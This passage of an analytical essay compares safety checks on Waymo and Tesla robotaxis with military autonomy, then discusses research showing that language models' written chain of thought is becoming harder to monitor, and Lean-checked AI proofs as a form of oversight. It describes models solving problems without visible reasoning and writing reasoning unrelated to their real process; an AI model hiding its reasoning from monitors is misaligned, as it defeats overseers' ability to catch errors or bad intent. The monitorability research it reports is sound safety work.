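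The mix of roads can also distort a crash rate. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles in cities and once per four million on freeways. A fleet that divides its miles equally between them has 0.63 crashes per million miles. If it loses access to freeways, its rate rises by 60 percent to 1, although its software hasn't changed. Motorhead reports that the city share of Tesla's supervised miles grew from 36 to 42 percent. Under the same assumption, that would raise the overall rate by only about 9 percent, which is too little to explain a much larger increase.

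Waymo lost access to freeways in California in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department said that three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and that another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

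Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, which Sinkewicz (2026) describes in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole fleet, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Both figures are counts of cars that carried the software, whether or not they malfunctioned.

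On 6 November, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a review of 2,895 Waymo cars over failures to stop for school buses. Waymo had finished installing a software fix a year earlier, but most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after it, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet established a cause.

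Tesla faces a similar but milder complaint. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, opened in October, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence is three videos.

Traffic law is exact about most of this. A car must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and must stay out of a closed lane. Waymo has the most elaborate checking in the market, but its cars still broke basic rules like these. Its validation layer compares paths with traffic law, which can't help if the software fails to register that the arm is out or that the cones close the lane, if engineers left the rule out, or if the learned checker misapplied it. The public record doesn't show which of these happened.

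Waymo leads Tesla in driverless distance and published evidence of safety. Tesla has simpler hardware, without lidar, and its supervised software already drives over a much larger area. Neither company has a clean record with regulators. Waymo's success is good evidence that a company can compete while using a separate check. It is weaker evidence that the check caused the success, because Waymo also has more kinds of sensor, detailed maps and far more driverless experience. No published trial compares its cars with the check on and off.

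### Why roads are an easier place to keep limits

If a robotaxi company removes its safety checks, regulators can demand data, order a recall or close the freeways to it, and injured people can sue. In the race model described earlier, these penalties reduce the assurance cost, and make it negative if they exceed what the company saves by skipping the checks. By contrast, an army often sets the requirements for a weapon, approves it and uses it, and foreign civilians injured by the weapon usually have little chance of suing.

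Self-driving cars on public roads also don't face an enemy. A few people may put a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet as a prank, but nobody spends months working out how close another vehicle must get before the robotaxi brakes. An opponent who learned the parameters of a military convoy's following rule could stop the whole column with a single vehicle.

Carmakers have other advantages that armies lack. Waymo can map a city in advance and correct the map every day. It can also use lidar and radar, but a military vehicle may have to rely on cameras because an enemy could detect lidar and radar signals. A taxi in doubt can usually slow down and stop. Separate checks have survived in self-driving cars under outside pressure to keep them, and military vehicles would need some substitute for that pressure.

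### Reasoning that models no longer write down

General AI is a less encouraging example. Language models usually work through hard problems in writing before they answer. People and monitoring software can check this "chain of thought" for signs of mistakes or bad intentions, much as an officer might review a formula before launch.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties on which such oversight depends are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. A Chinese article on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that earlier models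 could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that take about 40.

The readable steps may become less necessary as a side effect of better text prediction, which developers will keep pursuing because it makes models more capable in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at working without written reasoning as their initial training improves their text prediction. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with text prediction and urges every leading company to publish its own figures.

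Written reasoning takes time and computing power, but developers have a commercial reason to keep it as long as it improves the answers. If a model can reach the same answers without writing out its reasoning, keeping the text for oversight becomes an alignment tax, meaning extra time and computing power spent only on safety. The formal layer could likewise lose its commercial justification if newer language models keep narrowing its lead over direct planning.

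Companies can recover some of the lost readability if they pay for extra training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its eventual output. This stage helped monitors in all three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less readable, and it also improved models without that damage.

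However, written reasoning is only loosely comparable to a formal specification. It emerged because it helped models solve problems, and a model can skip it or write reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Designers can make a drone's motors accept only commands that have passed a check, and the language model can't learn to skip that check. The warning applies more directly to systems that explain themselves in English, such as Alpamayo, because the explanation may not determine how the vehicle moves.

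### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Formal work now takes much less effort than it did. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

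Checking the proof took very little time for its size. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. One independent checking program went through the complete exported proof in under 28 minutes, or about 10,000 lines of the original code per second. Finding the proof was harder, and AI is now taking over much of that kind of work.

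This could weaken the argument that competition will strip out formal layers. If an AI system can prove overnight that a drone's geofence still works after a software update, and an ordinary computer can check the proof by morning, an army under time pressure has much less to gain by skipping the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a separate program checks it. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme relies on this trend.

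The certification also shows which part still needs people. The Lean community had to establish four things:

- The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already vetted that statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reproduced this.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the vetted statement. Two independent tools compared them.
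- The proof itself is valid. Several checkers accepted it, and two of those come with proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Software did nearly all the work on the last three checks. A military system could copy the third directly, by confirming that the formula its planner executes is identical to the one an officer approved. The first is much harder to copy, because mathematicians had years to examine one statement, while a commander may issue a new order every few minutes and have nobody nearby who reads temporal logic.

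A checked proof can also be hard to understand. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) points out that the proof still lacks a full explanation for human readers. The missing explanation doesn't make the proof less certain, and a commander could likewise rely on a geofence proof without reading it. But if a drone turned back at the wrong moment, no one could work out what to change just from knowing that the proof was valid.

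The larger difference is that checking a mathematical statement, unlike a fact about the world, doesn't require a sensor. For example, no sensor is needed to determine whether a complex number is a zero of the function that the Riemann hypothesis describes. AI may soon write and prove everything else about the Line Bravo order with almost no effort, but a detector will still have to determine whether "crossed" is true, and a camouflaged truck will be as hard to identify as before.
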